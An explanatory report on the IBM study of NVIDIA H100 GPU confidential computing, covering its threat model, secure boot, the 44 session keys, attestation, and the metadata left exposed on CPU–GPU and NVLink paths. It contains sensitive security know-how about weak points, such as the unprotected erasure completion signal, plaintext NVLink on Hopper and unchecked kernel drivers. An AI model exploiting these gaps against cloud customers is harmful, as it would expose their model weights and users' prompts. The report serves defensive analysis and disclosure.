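# IBM Research's Security Analysis of NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing

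## What does GPU confidential computing promise, and what did the IBM study examine?

GPU confidential computing (GPU-CC) is an operating mode of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the chips companies use to train and run large AI models. It is meant to keep data, program code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) secret from whoever runs the server. The H100 was the first GPU to have it. NVIDIA gave early users access in July 2023 and later made the mode generally available with version 12.4 of CUDA, its software for programming GPUs.

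NVIDIA has published only a partial account of how the mode works internally. In July 2025, six researchers at IBM Research and two at Ohio State University posted *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). They reconstructed the mechanism from scattered documents and their own experiments, and looked for information that it leaves exposed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems. In this report, "the IBM study" means both versions.

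### Why a confidential virtual machine is not enough

Encryption has long protected data crossing a network or stored on a disk, but a processor normally computes on unencrypted values. Data is therefore readable in memory while a program is using it, and anyone who controls the machine can read it. On a rented server, that means the cloud company, its administrators, or an intruder. Confidential computing is hardware protection for data in use. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, quote the definition from the industry's standards group, the Confidential Computing Consortium, which says that computation takes place in a "hardware-based attested Trusted Execution Environment". "Attested" means that the hardware can produce a signed report proving its identity and state to someone else.

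CPUs supported confidential computing before GPUs did. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV, with SEV-SNP as its stronger form) let a customer run a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The CPU gives each CVM its own temporary key, and an encryption engine in the memory controller encrypts data the CVM writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the CVM reads it back. The host, meaning the server's operating system, its hypervisor (the program that runs virtual machines) and its administrators, can read only ciphertext from that memory.

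Disks and network cards fit into this arrangement fairly easily. They can't access the CVM's private memory, so the CVM encrypts outgoing data and puts the ciphertext in a staging buffer, which is shared memory that both the device and the host can read. The device then stores or sends the ciphertext without needing to decrypt it.

Gu and colleagues point out that code and data must sit in GPU memory in plaintext before the GPU can run anything. Suppose a company loads its model's weights into a CVM and sends them to a GPU in ordinary mode. The CVM stops protecting the weights once they leave it. Somebody can tap them as they cross PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, and the host's administrators can read them in GPU memory through address windows that the GPU opens on PCIe.

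GPU-CC extends the protected zone to the GPU. It blocks the host from accessing a large part of GPU memory (Gu and colleagues give 90% as an example), which NVIDIA calls the Compute Protected Region. The CVM and the GPU agree on session keys. The sender encrypts data before placing it in a staging buffer, and the receiver decrypts it. NVIDIA's drivers and the GPU handle this, so most existing AI applications run without modification.

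GPU-CC depends on the CPU's protection because the driver that negotiates the keys and encrypts the data runs on the CPU, inside the CVM. In an ordinary virtual machine, the host could read the keys or the weights from system memory, and the GPU's protections would do little to stop it. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) therefore requires a CPU with TDX, SEV-SNP or Arm's equivalent. Nertney and Mandakolathur ask for TDX or SEV, and recommend SEV-SNP on AMD machines to defend against attacks that tamper with memory. A serious break of the CPU's protection is thus also a break of GPU-CC, however well NVIDIA has built its own part.

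Academic groups tried to build confidential GPUs before NVIDIA did, but they could not change the chip. Gu and colleagues write that Graviton, a 2018 proposal to modify the GPU's command processor, could be tested only in emulation. HIX, a 2019 proposal to change the CPU–GPU connection, gave no protection against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. NVIDIA could build the functions it wanted into its hardware and firmware (the low-level software on the GPU's internal processors), but outsiders cannot easily check them.

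### What the attacker may do

A threat model is the statement of which attackers and attacks a system is meant to withstand. The one for GPU-CC starts from the CPU version and adds the GPU. As Gu and colleagues set it out, the attacker may be an outsider who has broken into the cloud's management system or a malicious administrator, with remote or physical access to the machine. Such an attacker can:

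- control the host's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor, and access its system memory;
- change the GPU's settings, including the GPU-CC setting itself, from the host or through the server's separate management controller;
- load different firmware onto the GPU;
- take the GPU away from one virtual machine and hand it to another;
- sit on the PCIe connection, record the traffic and tamper with it.

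These capabilities give the attacker nearly full control of the server, yet GPU-CC is supposed to keep the customer's data and code secret and unaltered. Most of its parts can be understood as defenses against specific attacks on the list. Firmware signature checks guard against an attacker who reflashes the GPU, attestation against one who quietly changes its settings, and encryption against one who taps PCIe.

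NVIDIA excludes two kinds of attack from its threat model. Denial of service is the easier exclusion to accept, since whoever runs a server can always cut its power, and encryption can't prevent that. If an attacker corrupts a command and the GPU then rejects it, Gu and colleagues count that as denial of service, so it is also out of scope in the IBM study.

The other exclusion is "sophisticated" physical attacks. Nertney keeps "basic" ones in scope, such as using an interposer, a device plugged in between two components to record what passes. For the H100, the important excluded case is opening the chip package. The GPU's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as its computing cores, so to read the traffic between them, an attacker would have to cut the package open and probe the connections inside. In its threat model, NVIDIA treats this as highly impractical.

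The H100 protects its on-package memory with access control rather than encryption. A firewall blocks outside requests to the protected region, but the weights inside are in plaintext. CPUs with confidential computing do encrypt their memory, which normally sits in separate modules on the motherboard where an interposer can reach it. NVIDIA seems to make the same distinction among its own GPUs. Its August 2025 release notes list a newer card, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which has memory external to the GPU and encrypts the traffic between the two (NVIDIA, 2025).

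An attacker may reassign a GPU from one customer to another, and anything the first customer left in its unencrypted memory would then be readable. The GPU therefore has to wipe its memory and delete its keys before the next customer uses it. NVIDIA's description of attacks on the package itself as "highly impractical" is a judgement about how much effort an attacker will spend, and the IBM study adopts it without testing it.

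### Why outsiders had to reconstruct it

Customers need to do little more than turn GPU-CC on, but Gu and colleagues describe three obstacles for researchers who want to check whether it does what NVIDIA promises. First, detailed specifications are scarce. Second, most of the code is closed. NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel drivers, which run inside the operating system, but the main CUDA libraries and the GPU firmware are proprietary. Third, the design is complicated because NVIDIA had to add confidential computing to a large body of software built for GPUs without it. This meant changing several layers of drivers and spreading the new functions over several processors on the chip.

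NVIDIA's own descriptions differ on which internal processor switches the GPU into confidential mode, with its patents identifying one and a 2023 conference talk another. Gu and colleagues could not determine which is correct. They argue that the difference doesn't affect security because both processors are inside the trusted zone, which seems fair. Still, the discrepancy suggests how little an outsider can establish about even a basic step.

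### How the researchers worked, and what they had to guess

The researchers' slides for the 2026 conference describe the method as "Infer the unknown from the known". The known part was mainly the open kernel drivers. The researchers added logging code to these drivers to record the commands sent to the GPU and its replies. The commands appear in the log as numeric codes, so the researchers extracted the meanings of 1,588 codes from NVIDIA's development kit and substituted them. They also timed 4,394 memory transfers over the life of one CVM and wrote a program that deliberately causes memory errors to trace how the GPU reports them.

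Researchers working on a system called PipeLLM had already found that the closed-source CUDA driver calls OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library. Gu and colleagues therefore ran a small test program with a modified copy of OpenSSL that captured every cryptographic operation the driver requested. They could then match the keys in those calls to the keys the open driver had derived, and so identify which part of the GPU the CUDA driver was communicating with.

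The researchers also took the attacker's position on the host. They dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor to see what an administrator would see there. They ran a scanning program on two H100s, one in ordinary mode and one with GPU-CC on, and compared the results. The program read the GPU's whole 16-megabyte window of control registers in about 4.2 million reads of four bytes each.

All of these instruments sit outside the GPU. They give good evidence about what crosses PCIe, in what form and under which key, and about what the host can read. The researchers had to rely on NVIDIA's patents, talks, forum posts and source-code comments for what happens inside the chip. Where those sources were insufficient, they offered what they call reasoned speculation.

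They mark it as such, and the label is particularly relevant in two places. One is the start-up of the GPU's dedicated security processor, whose firmware they never saw loading. The other is how CUDA launches a program on the GPU, a step that every AI workload depends on. The researchers could watch the CUDA driver fetch its keys and call the encryption library, but they could not follow how it protects the launch instructions, the program's arguments or the command queues. On those points, the IBM study describes what a secure design ought to encrypt and offers a plausible guess at how NVIDIA does it, which is much weaker evidence than seeing the ciphertext.

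### The test machine and the two versions

Gu and colleagues ran the experiments on a server with two AMD EPYC 9634 processors, SEV-SNP enabled, and eight 80-gigabyte H100 GPUs. They assigned only one GPU at a time to a CVM because the software did not yet allow more. They set up two CVMs, one with NVIDIA driver 550.54.15 and CUDA 12.4, the other with driver 570.86.15 and CUDA 12.8. Having more than one driver version was useful because NVIDIA was still changing the design. Older drivers reused an existing key to sign memory-wiping commands, while the latest one they examined has separate keys for this. Because the host used AMD processors, any conclusions about Intel TDX hosts are extrapolations, though probably safe ones where the behaviour comes from NVIDIA's driver.

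The main experiments look the same in both versions. The 2026 slides repeat the preprint's register scan, key count and memory dump. The revisions are mostly to the framing, which now has three parts (the components, the start-up and the data paths). The slides also give a longer, more carefully organized account of what CUDA should protect and update the description of NVIDIA's products.

The preprint described multi-GPU confidential computing as disabled on the H100. By 2026, Gu and colleagues could report that NVIDIA had made a mode called Protected PCIe generally available with CUDA 12.8. This mode gives a single CVM eight GPUs and encrypts traffic over PCIe, but not over NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of NVLink encryption to performance. It leaves a gap in protection for models too large for one GPU. The IBM study did not test Protected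 PCIe, which needs newer GPU firmware than the study's machine had.

The preprint also discussed Blackwell, the chip generation after Hopper, which was expected to encrypt the PCIe link directly and let the GPU read a CVM's private memory without a staging buffer. The 2026 version reports that, as of NVIDIA's driver 590, both Hopper and Blackwell still moved encrypted data through staging buffers, and that Linux first supported encrypting the link only in February 2026. The mechanism the researchers examined was therefore still current when they published the revision.

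Gu and colleagues reported all their security findings to NVIDIA's product security team. They mention no reply or fix, and NVIDIA does not appear to have published either. The 2025 and 2026 entries in NVIDIA's public list of people who have reported flaws include none of the eight authors. The known issues in NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, published a month after the preprint, include none of the study's findings. This is weak evidence about what NVIDIA did privately, because a company can change a driver without announcing it or decide that this kind of leak does not deserve an entry. The same release notes require H100 firmware 96.00.D9 or later for GPU-CC, and the researchers tested 96.00.61, so some of what they saw may have changed since. Checking this would require repeating the experiments on current firmware.

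## How does an H100 start securely and prove its state?

Before a customer can safely send data to an H100, the GPU has to load genuine firmware, shut the host out of its memory, agree on keys with the driver in the CVM, and produce evidence of its state. NVIDIA divided this work among four kinds of component on the chip:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks firmware. It starts from code fixed permanently in the chip and finishes its own start-up before the driver loads.
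- The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the GPU's control software and agrees on keys with the CVM. It communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel driver.
- SEC2, or the Secure Processor, handles security tasks such as wiping memory and checking signed commands. It can decrypt and verify data but can't encrypt it.
- The copy engines move data in and out of GPU memory. They encrypt whatever leaves protected GPU memory, and they decrypt and check whatever enters it.

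The processors that run the AI calculations are separate from these. In confidential mode, the hardware stops them from reading or writing outside protected GPU memory, so their results have to leave through a component that encrypts them.

NVIDIA's sources differ on which component produces the attestation report, as they do on which one switches the GPU into confidential mode. Its patents describe SEC2 as producing the report. Gu and colleagues interpret a 2023 conference talk, *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), as assigning that role to the FSP. The talk's diagrams of the H100 include the FSP and the GSP but not SEC2. In a 2024 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, an NVIDIA engineer says that a separate partition of the GSP's software signs the report.

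Gu and colleagues don't think this disagreement matters either, since both processors are trusted and the customer follows the same procedure whichever one signs. That is reasonable for a customer, who has to trust all of this firmware anyway. But an outside reviewer looking for a flaw that would expose the signing key can't tell which firmware to examine.

### From reset to running firmware

The untrusted host, or the server's management controller, turns GPU-CC on by writing the setting to a memory chip attached to the GPU, which applies it at the next reset. Nobody can change the mode of a running GPU. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list three modes: off, on and "devtools". In devtools mode, the driver follows the same code paths as in confidential mode, but the protections are off so that developers can measure performance. A dishonest host could choose this mode without telling the customer,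 so the attestation report records which mode is active.

At reset, the GPU's firmware wipes the memory and any old keys, sets up a firewall, and only then opens the PCIe connection. The firmware checks form a chain, in which each component verifies the next before starting it:

1. Some boards carry a separate Microchip controller that checks the FSP's firmware. The FSP's permanent start-up code checks it too.
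2. NVIDIA's driver, running in the CVM, unpacks two pieces of firmware for the GSP: a small loader and the main control software. It places both in ordinary system memory, where the host could alter them.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file), a public key and a signature.
4. The FSP copies the loader, checks its signature and starts it.
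5. The loader copies the main control software into GPU memory, checks it and starts it.

In steps 4 and 5, the GPU copies the firmware before checking it, so a host gains nothing by changing the original after the check. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the same sequence and specifies a SHA-384 hash and a 3,072-bit RSA signature. It doesn't explain how the FSP verifies that the public key in the message is NVIDIA's. Presumably the chip holds a permanent copy or hash of the right key, since otherwise an attacker could supply a different key and a matching signature.

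The engineer on NVIDIA's forum puts SEC2 last in the chain, after the GSP, but Gu and colleagues could not confirm this because the handover happens inside the chip.

A valid signature shows that NVIDIA released the firmware, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. NVIDIA can revoke old firmware, but the customer still needs to know which version is running, and one purpose of attestation is to provide that information.

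### One master secret and 44 keys

Once the GSP is running, the driver opens a session with it using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The two sides end up with a shared master secret that never crosses PCIe in readable form. They then derive a set of session keys from it, each for one kind of traffic. Gu and colleagues list them by component:

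| Component | What the keys protect | Calculation | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory errors (2) | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| SEC2 | Application, kernel-driver and memory-wiping channels, each with an encryption key and a signing key | 3 × 2 | 6 |
| Copy engines | Eight engines, with traffic in two directions, for applications and for the kernel driver | 8 × 2 × 2 | 32 |
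| Total | | | 44 |

Using separate keys limits the damage if one leaks. Someone who obtained an application's key for one copy engine could not use it to read the kernel driver's traffic or data going in the other direction. Several channels can share a copy engine and its keys, but each channel keeps its own counters and advances them with every message. If the host records an encrypted message and resends it, the counter no longer matches and the check fails.

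Using separate keys doesn't help if the master secret leaks, because all 44 keys come from it. The driver holds that secret inside the CVM, so only the CPU's protection stops the host from reading it. The GPU allows only one driver session per reset. If the driver exits, the GPU locks until a reset, which wipes its memory. Operators therefore have to keep the driver loaded even when no program is using the GPU.

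*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a report by the Athens security company CENSUS, reached the same total three months before the IBM preprint. CENSUS found 112 slots in the driver's key store: 10 for the GSP, 6 for SEC2 and 96 for the copy engines. The store has room for 16 copy engines with six slots each, but the H100 configuration uses eight engines with four keys each. Those 32 keys, together with the keys for the GSP and SEC2, occupy 44 slots.

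Both counts describe the driver's side, so their agreement mostly confirms that the two teams understood the driver correctly. One of the 44 keys also seems unnecessary, since Gu and colleagues found that the driver derives an encryption key for the memory-wiping channel but never uses it.

### What the host can still read

The firewall blocks the host from accessing protected GPU memory and most of the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to configure the GPU and read its status. Gu and colleagues measured how much the firewall hides by scanning the registers, with 4.2 million reads in each mode.

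In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads (about 333,000) returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error code. With GPU-CC on, 0.02% (1,042 reads) returned a non-zero value, 0.19% returned an error code, and 99.78% returned zero.

The host can still read these 1,042 locations, but the scan doesn't show that it can do any harm with what it reads. NVIDIA publishes no specification of the registers, so the researchers don't know what most of them contain. Some have to stay open so the host can manage the GPU, for example to reset it. An attacker would need to find a register whose value changes with the customer's data or keys, or one that weakens the protection when the host writes to it. The researchers did not test for either. They only read the registers and compared how many answered in each mode. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud add that confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters,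 which would otherwise be obvious places to look for such a leak.

More than 1,042 registers could be readable. The firewall returns zero for a blocked register, so the scan can't distinguish it from an open register that contains zero. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why the host needs them. The request seems modest, since NVIDIA could answer it without revealing much about the rest of the design.

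### How the GPU proves its state

The customer can't see any of this start-up, and the host could lie about it. Attestation is meant to solve this. A program called a verifier, running inside the CVM or on a remote server, checks signed evidence from the GPU.

NVIDIA fuses a secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements (hashes) of its early firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different attestation key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the GPU's attestation reports.

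The verifier then collects a chain of five certificates. Each vouches for the one before it:

1. The attestation certificate contains the public key for checking reports.
2. The device identity certificate identifies this particular GPU.
3. The provisioner certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signed the device's certificate.
4. The model certificate links the provisioner to the root.
5. The root certificate belongs to NVIDIA and is the starting point for trust.

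The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates, and the driver supplies the rest of the chain. A compromised driver could supply a false root with a matching false chain, so the verifier discards the root it receives and uses its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.

If the chain is valid, the verifier requests the attestation report and sends a fresh random number with the request. The GPU must include that number in the signed report, which prevents the host from passing off an old report as new. The report contains 64 measurement records, along with unhashed information such as the driver and firmware versions. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the measurements cover security fuses, the firmware stored on the board, the firmware that the driver loads, and settings such as the firewall and the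 debugging interfaces. Some measurements stay fixed for the whole session, while others can change after start-up, so a customer may have reason to request a report more than once.

The verifier next needs reference values to compare with the measurements. NVIDIA produces files of these values when it builds each driver and each version of the board's firmware, and distributes them from a central server, as NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service explains. The verifier downloads the two files for the versions named in the report, checks NVIDIA's signatures on them, and compares their values with the measurements. If everything matches, the customer can set the GPU to "ready", and CUDA programs can then use it.

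A mismatch can come from a legitimate repair as well as an attack. NVIDIA issued an advisory about H100-generation GPUs on which its diagnostics had blown fuses to permanently disable faulty memory channels. This changed the measurements, and older drivers didn't recognize the new values, so attestation could fail on a sound GPU until its owner updated the driver.

### What the attestation report covers

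A successful check supports four conclusions:

- The GPU is a genuine NVIDIA device, and NVIDIA has not revoked its certificate.
- Its firmware matches a version that NVIDIA released.
- Its security settings are as expected, including the confidential mode.
- The GPU produced the report in response to this request.

The check doesn't identify the program or AI model running on the GPU. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 detailed entries that its verification tools can report. They include the hardware model, a device identifier, the driver version, whether debugging is enabled, and the results of the certificate and measurement checks. None identifies a program, a container (a packaged application) or an AI model. A GPU training a dangerous model and one running a medical chatbot could therefore produce equally valid reports.

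The CPU's attestation can fill part of this gap, because it measures the software the CVM started with. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe how Microsoft's Azure cloud can add the GPU's measurements to the CVM's record, so a remote party can check both together. Identifying the model would still require trusted software inside the CVM to measure the model's files and report the result.

NVIDIA's attestation also lacks a direct check of the kernel driver, even though its tools compare "driver" measurements. In another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified kernel driver. The reply explains that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

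This matters because the driver holds the master secret. A malicious driver could start a genuine GPU with genuine firmware, pass every GPU check, and send the session keys to someone else. CENSUS gives the same warning and recommends verifying the driver from the CPU side, using Linux features that check files or whole disks against known hashes. Unlike customers who build their own CVM image, those relying on another company's CVM don't know which driver it contains, so they need evidence from the CPU as well as the GPU.

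### Which steps rest on trust in NVIDIA

A customer can run NVIDIA's verifier locally and check every signature. At each step, though, the signature only shows that NVIDIA or its hardware vouches for something:

| Step | What the customer can check | What the customer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | The certificates lead to NVIDIA's root | NVIDIA certified only genuine GPUs and protected their secret keys |
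| Revocation | The answer is recent and correctly signed | NVIDIA knows about compromised devices and revokes them |
| Measurements | The GPU signed the report and included the right random number | The GPU's hardware and firmware measure its state correctly |
| Reference values | NVIDIA signed the files and the values match | The firmware behind those values is safe |

The reference values are probably the weakest point for an independent check. The firmware is closed, so a customer can't compile it and confirm that the result has the expected hash. A match with the reference values shows only that the GPU is running what NVIDIA intended. That may be enough for a company worried about a dishonest cloud provider, since it has already chosen to trust NVIDIA's chip. It is much less useful to someone who doubts NVIDIA or fears that a government could compel it to sign altered firmware.

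### The CENSUS test on Google Cloud

CENSUS tried the procedure on early-access Google Cloud machines with H100s and Intel CPUs. Its report therefore gives some evidence about Intel TDX, whereas the IBM study used an AMD server. CENSUS found that the core attestation steps worked as expected for both the CPU and the GPU. It did not try to forge an attestation report, so its results don't show whether attestation withstands attack.

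Combining the two attestations was harder. Intel offers a service for checking a CVM and its GPU together, but compatibility problems kept it from working on Google Cloud, so CENSUS built its own link. A server in the CVM created a certificate and put its hash in the CPU's signed report. The client checked that report, opened an encrypted connection using the same certificate, and received the result of the GPU's attestation over it. This tied the GPU result to a CVM that the client had already verified. However, because the server rather than the client chose the random number for the GPU's report, the client had to rely on the CPU's evidence that the server was running trustworthy code.

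NVIDIA driver 565 crashed the CVM's operating system; the deployment guide specified version 550. CENSUS could not divide one GPU among several customers, a feature that NVIDIA advertises for the H100, and did not establish why. It also noted that the attestation report does not record the "ready" setting, which does stop programs from running too early.

On the CPU side, the customer must also trust Google and Intel. Google lets customers verify the CVM's start-up firmware but doesn't provide its source code, and CENSUS found no way to rebuild Intel's TDX module and confirm its measurement. Intel can also derive the private key that certifies a CPU's attestation key, so in principle it could sign a false report that passes every certificate check, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. CENSUS did find an accidental bug in Intel's attestation service and reported it to Intel. It advises customers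 to compare the service's answer with the CPU's original report.

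## What stays exposed when data and model weights move to the GPU?

Once the attestation reports pass verification, a model owner can load the model. Everything the CVM sends to the GPU passes through staging buffers, which the host can read and alter. Encryption protects the data's content in these buffers, but Gu and colleagues found that it leaves some metadata unencrypted.

### How a block of weights reaches the GPU

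The owner can send the weights to the server as an encrypted file and hold back the decryption key. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* recommends releasing such keys to the CVM only after the CPU and GPU have passed attestation. The CVM then decrypts the file into its private memory. From there, a block of weights probably takes this route:

1. The AI application asks CUDA to copy the block to the GPU.
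2. The CUDA driver encrypts the block inside the CVM, using the session key for one copy engine. The encryption also produces an authentication tag, a short code that depends on both the key and the data.
3. The driver places the ciphertext and the tag in a staging buffer.
4. The copy engine fetches them over PCIe.
5. The copy engine checks the tag and decrypts the block into protected GPU memory, where the computing cores can use it.

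If the host changes the ciphertext in the buffer, the tag no longer matches and the transfer fails. Results return by the reverse route under a different key.

Gu and colleagues saw CUDA's calls to its encryption library but had to infer the rest of the CUDA path, and they list that path's security as unknown.

A later measurement supports part of the inference. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) moved 8.25 GiB of data from a Blackwell B200 back to the CPU while monitoring the encryption library. They counted 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB, so the driver decrypted at least as much data as the test program moved. Each call covered about 517 KB, which matched the size of the staging buffer. The test used a newer chip and driver, and the data travelled in the opposite direction from weights being loaded, but it would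 be odd for NVIDIA to encrypt bulk data in only one direction.

There is less evidence about the smaller items that CUDA sends. To run a program on the GPU, CUDA also sends its code, its arguments (such as the dimensions of a calculation), a launch configuration that sets how the GPU divides the work, and the command queues. In ordinary mode, the CPU passes the arguments and launch configuration in plaintext. Gu and colleagues suggest that under GPU-CC the driver encrypts them and a security processor such as SEC2 fetches them. If NVIDIA had left one of these items unencrypted, the host still couldn't read the weights in transit, but the exposed item might reveal the sizes of the model's layers.

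### What the researchers found on the six data paths

CUDA is one of six data paths between the CVM and the GPU. NVIDIA's open-source drivers handle the other five, so Gu and colleagues could trace those in much more detail.

| Data path | Protected | Exposed to the host | Possible consequence | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control commands to and from the GSP | Content of commands and replies (encrypted) | Queue metadata, readable and alterable | The host can track activity and might reorder, repeat or skip commands | Encrypt the metadata as well |
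| Memory transfers through the GSP | Data (encrypted) | Time each transfer takes | The host may be able to tell large transfers from small ones | Make transfer times constant, or add random variation |
| Fault reports | Content (encrypted) | A pointer that moves with each new report | The host can see when memory errors occur; low risk | None specific to this path |
| Unified memory | Working commands and their completion signals (encrypted); set-up commands (signed) | Set-up commands, readable; their queue data and completion signals, unprotected | The host can observe set-up and might try to redirect it | Encrypt the set-up queue data and signals |
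| Memory erasure | Commands (signed) | Commands, readable; completion signals, readable and alterable | The host can observe erasure and might interfere with the completion signal | Strengthen protection of the whole channel |
| CUDA | Encryption seen, but coverage unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Encrypt all sensitive items or keep them in protected GPU memory |

The kernel driver uses **control commands** to set up and manage the GPU. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 command types from inside the CVM, where a host administrator can't see. From the host, they could read the metadata around each encrypted command, including its sequence number, its place in the queue and the number of queue slots it filled. They write that the number of slots can reveal the type of a longer command "with high accuracy", but give no figure.

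The host can also change the queue positions. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GPU process commands out of order, repeat them or skip some, but they report no experiment testing this. An attacker might gain little from it. If the command channel uses message counters, as the copy engines do, tampering would mostly cause errors, which the threat model excludes as denial of service.

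The kernel driver also moves small amounts of data through the GSP. The researchers timed 4,394 of these transfers. Those of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of it was spent sending the request, which takes a fixed time. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took measurably longer. An observer might therefore be able to sort transfers into two size groups, which reveals little. This result doesn't show that the host can time the loading of individual layers, because model weights should travel through the copy engines instead.

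When a program uses an invalid memory address, the GPU encrypts a fault report and leaves it in shared memory for the driver. The host can't read the report, but it can see a pointer advance when a report arrives. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because such errors are rare.

**Unified memory** gives the CPU and GPU a single address space and moves data between them as needed. SEC2 first sets up 16 pairs of secure channels using signed but unencrypted commands, which are always the same and contain no secrets. The queue data is unprotected, so the host might be able to point SEC2 at different commands, but SEC2 should reject any without a valid signature. Once running, the secure channels keep their queues in protected GPU memory and encrypt both the working commands and the completion signals.

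**Memory erasure.** When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite that memory. The host can read these commands but can't alter them without SEC2 detecting the change. However, the host can tamper with the signal SEC2 sends back when it finishes, because SEC2 cannot encrypt and Gu and colleagues found no key for protecting anything it sends to the driver.

A false signal could presumably cause the driver to treat memory as clean when it isn't. The damage would probably stay within one CVM, because the GPU wipes its memory at reset before another customer can use it. But a CVM may run programs for several users, and one program's leftover data could then leak to another program. Gu and colleagues did not test this. They ask NVIDIA to explain why SEC2 can't encrypt.

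### How serious the leaks are

Gu and colleagues write in their conference slides that GPU-CC "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They showed that the host can observe some of what the GPU is doing, and they identified places where the host might interfere. They call this possible interference a partial loss of integrity. They did not recover any weights, prompts or other customer data.

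Gu and colleagues cite two earlier projects, DeepSniffer (2020) and the Hermes attack (2021), as showing that someone who snoops on memory and PCIe traffic can reconstruct a deep-learning model. Encryption makes this harder, and Gu and colleagues did not test whether the metadata that remains exposed is enough to do it. A leaked architecture would also be a much smaller loss than leaked weights, particularly if the developer has already published the architecture.

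Some information would still leak even if NVIDIA adopted every remedy. Encryption does not hide how much data crosses a link, so a host that monitors the staging buffers while a model loads could estimate the model's size.

### A model that needs more than one GPU

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, needs 140 GB for its weights alone. The H100s in the IBM study have 80 GB each, so the model doesn't fit on one. Storing each parameter in one byte reduces the weights to 70 GB, but this can affect accuracy and leaves little room for the data the model needs while running. Otherwise, the model's owner has to spread it over several GPUs.

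On Hopper, splitting a model across GPUs means using Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine (CVM). If the software divides 140 GB of weights evenly, each GPU holds 17.5 GB. The weights are encrypted as they move from the CVM to each GPU, but the GPUs then have to exchange data over NVLink in plaintext.

On Hopper, only the copy engines could encrypt data travelling between GPUs, and sending everything through them slowed some workloads. NVIDIA therefore "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data" in this mode.

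The data an eavesdropper could capture depends on the workload. When a model answers questions, its weights normally stay in place while the GPUs exchange intermediate results, often at every layer. These results depend on users' prompts, so they may reveal private information. They also depend on the weights, but Gu and colleagues don't estimate how much of a model someone could reconstruct from these results. During training, the GPUs also exchange updates to the weights, and some training methods send the weights themselves. Software that loads a model onto one GPU and copies it to the others over NVLink would also expose the weights.

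A remote administrator should not be able to read this traffic easily, because the CVM controls the GPUs and the switches, and attestation in this mode covers both. Someone with physical access is the greater concern. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, confirms that a physical attack could compromise data on NVLink, but adds that an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment that can record and decode the signals because NVLink is proprietary. That is probably true of most attackers, but a government that wanted a frontier model's weights might be able to obtain the equipment.

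Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys while the CVM is running. NVIDIA warns in its August 2025 release notes that an attacker could collect ciphertext over a long period and try to break it, and that customers must restart the CVM to get new keys. This risk seems much smaller than that of sending data in plaintext.

The alternatives on Hopper are slow. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that linking separate single-GPU machines through their CPUs limits transfers to about 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB per second without confidential computing. The researchers also ran a 70-billion-parameter model entirely on Intel CPUs, which encrypt both their memory and the connection between processors. Each token (a word or part of one) took longer than the 200 milliseconds they had set as the limit for acceptable service.

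### What Blackwell changes

**NVLink encryption.** Blackwell has dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink, but the software came later than the chip. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list support for only one B200 per CVM. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported running eight B200s with NVLink encryption on driver 590. NVIDIA now lists this configuration for both the B200 and the B300.

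For the 70-billion-parameter model, this closes the most obvious gap in Protected PCIe. The performance loss varies with the workload. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of about 3% when eight B200s served a large model in a well-tuned set-up, and 10–13% in training. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured a 21% loss when fully retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on eight B300s. Both teams work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, but the losses they report don't make it look good.

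These performance tests don't establish that the encryption is secure, and the slowdown isn't good evidence that encryption is happening at all. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10–15 microseconds to each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs, but it also added 9–13 microseconds on Hopper, where NVLink traffic is in plaintext. They conclude that most of the delay comes from something other than encrypting the link. An independent check would have to examine the traffic itself.

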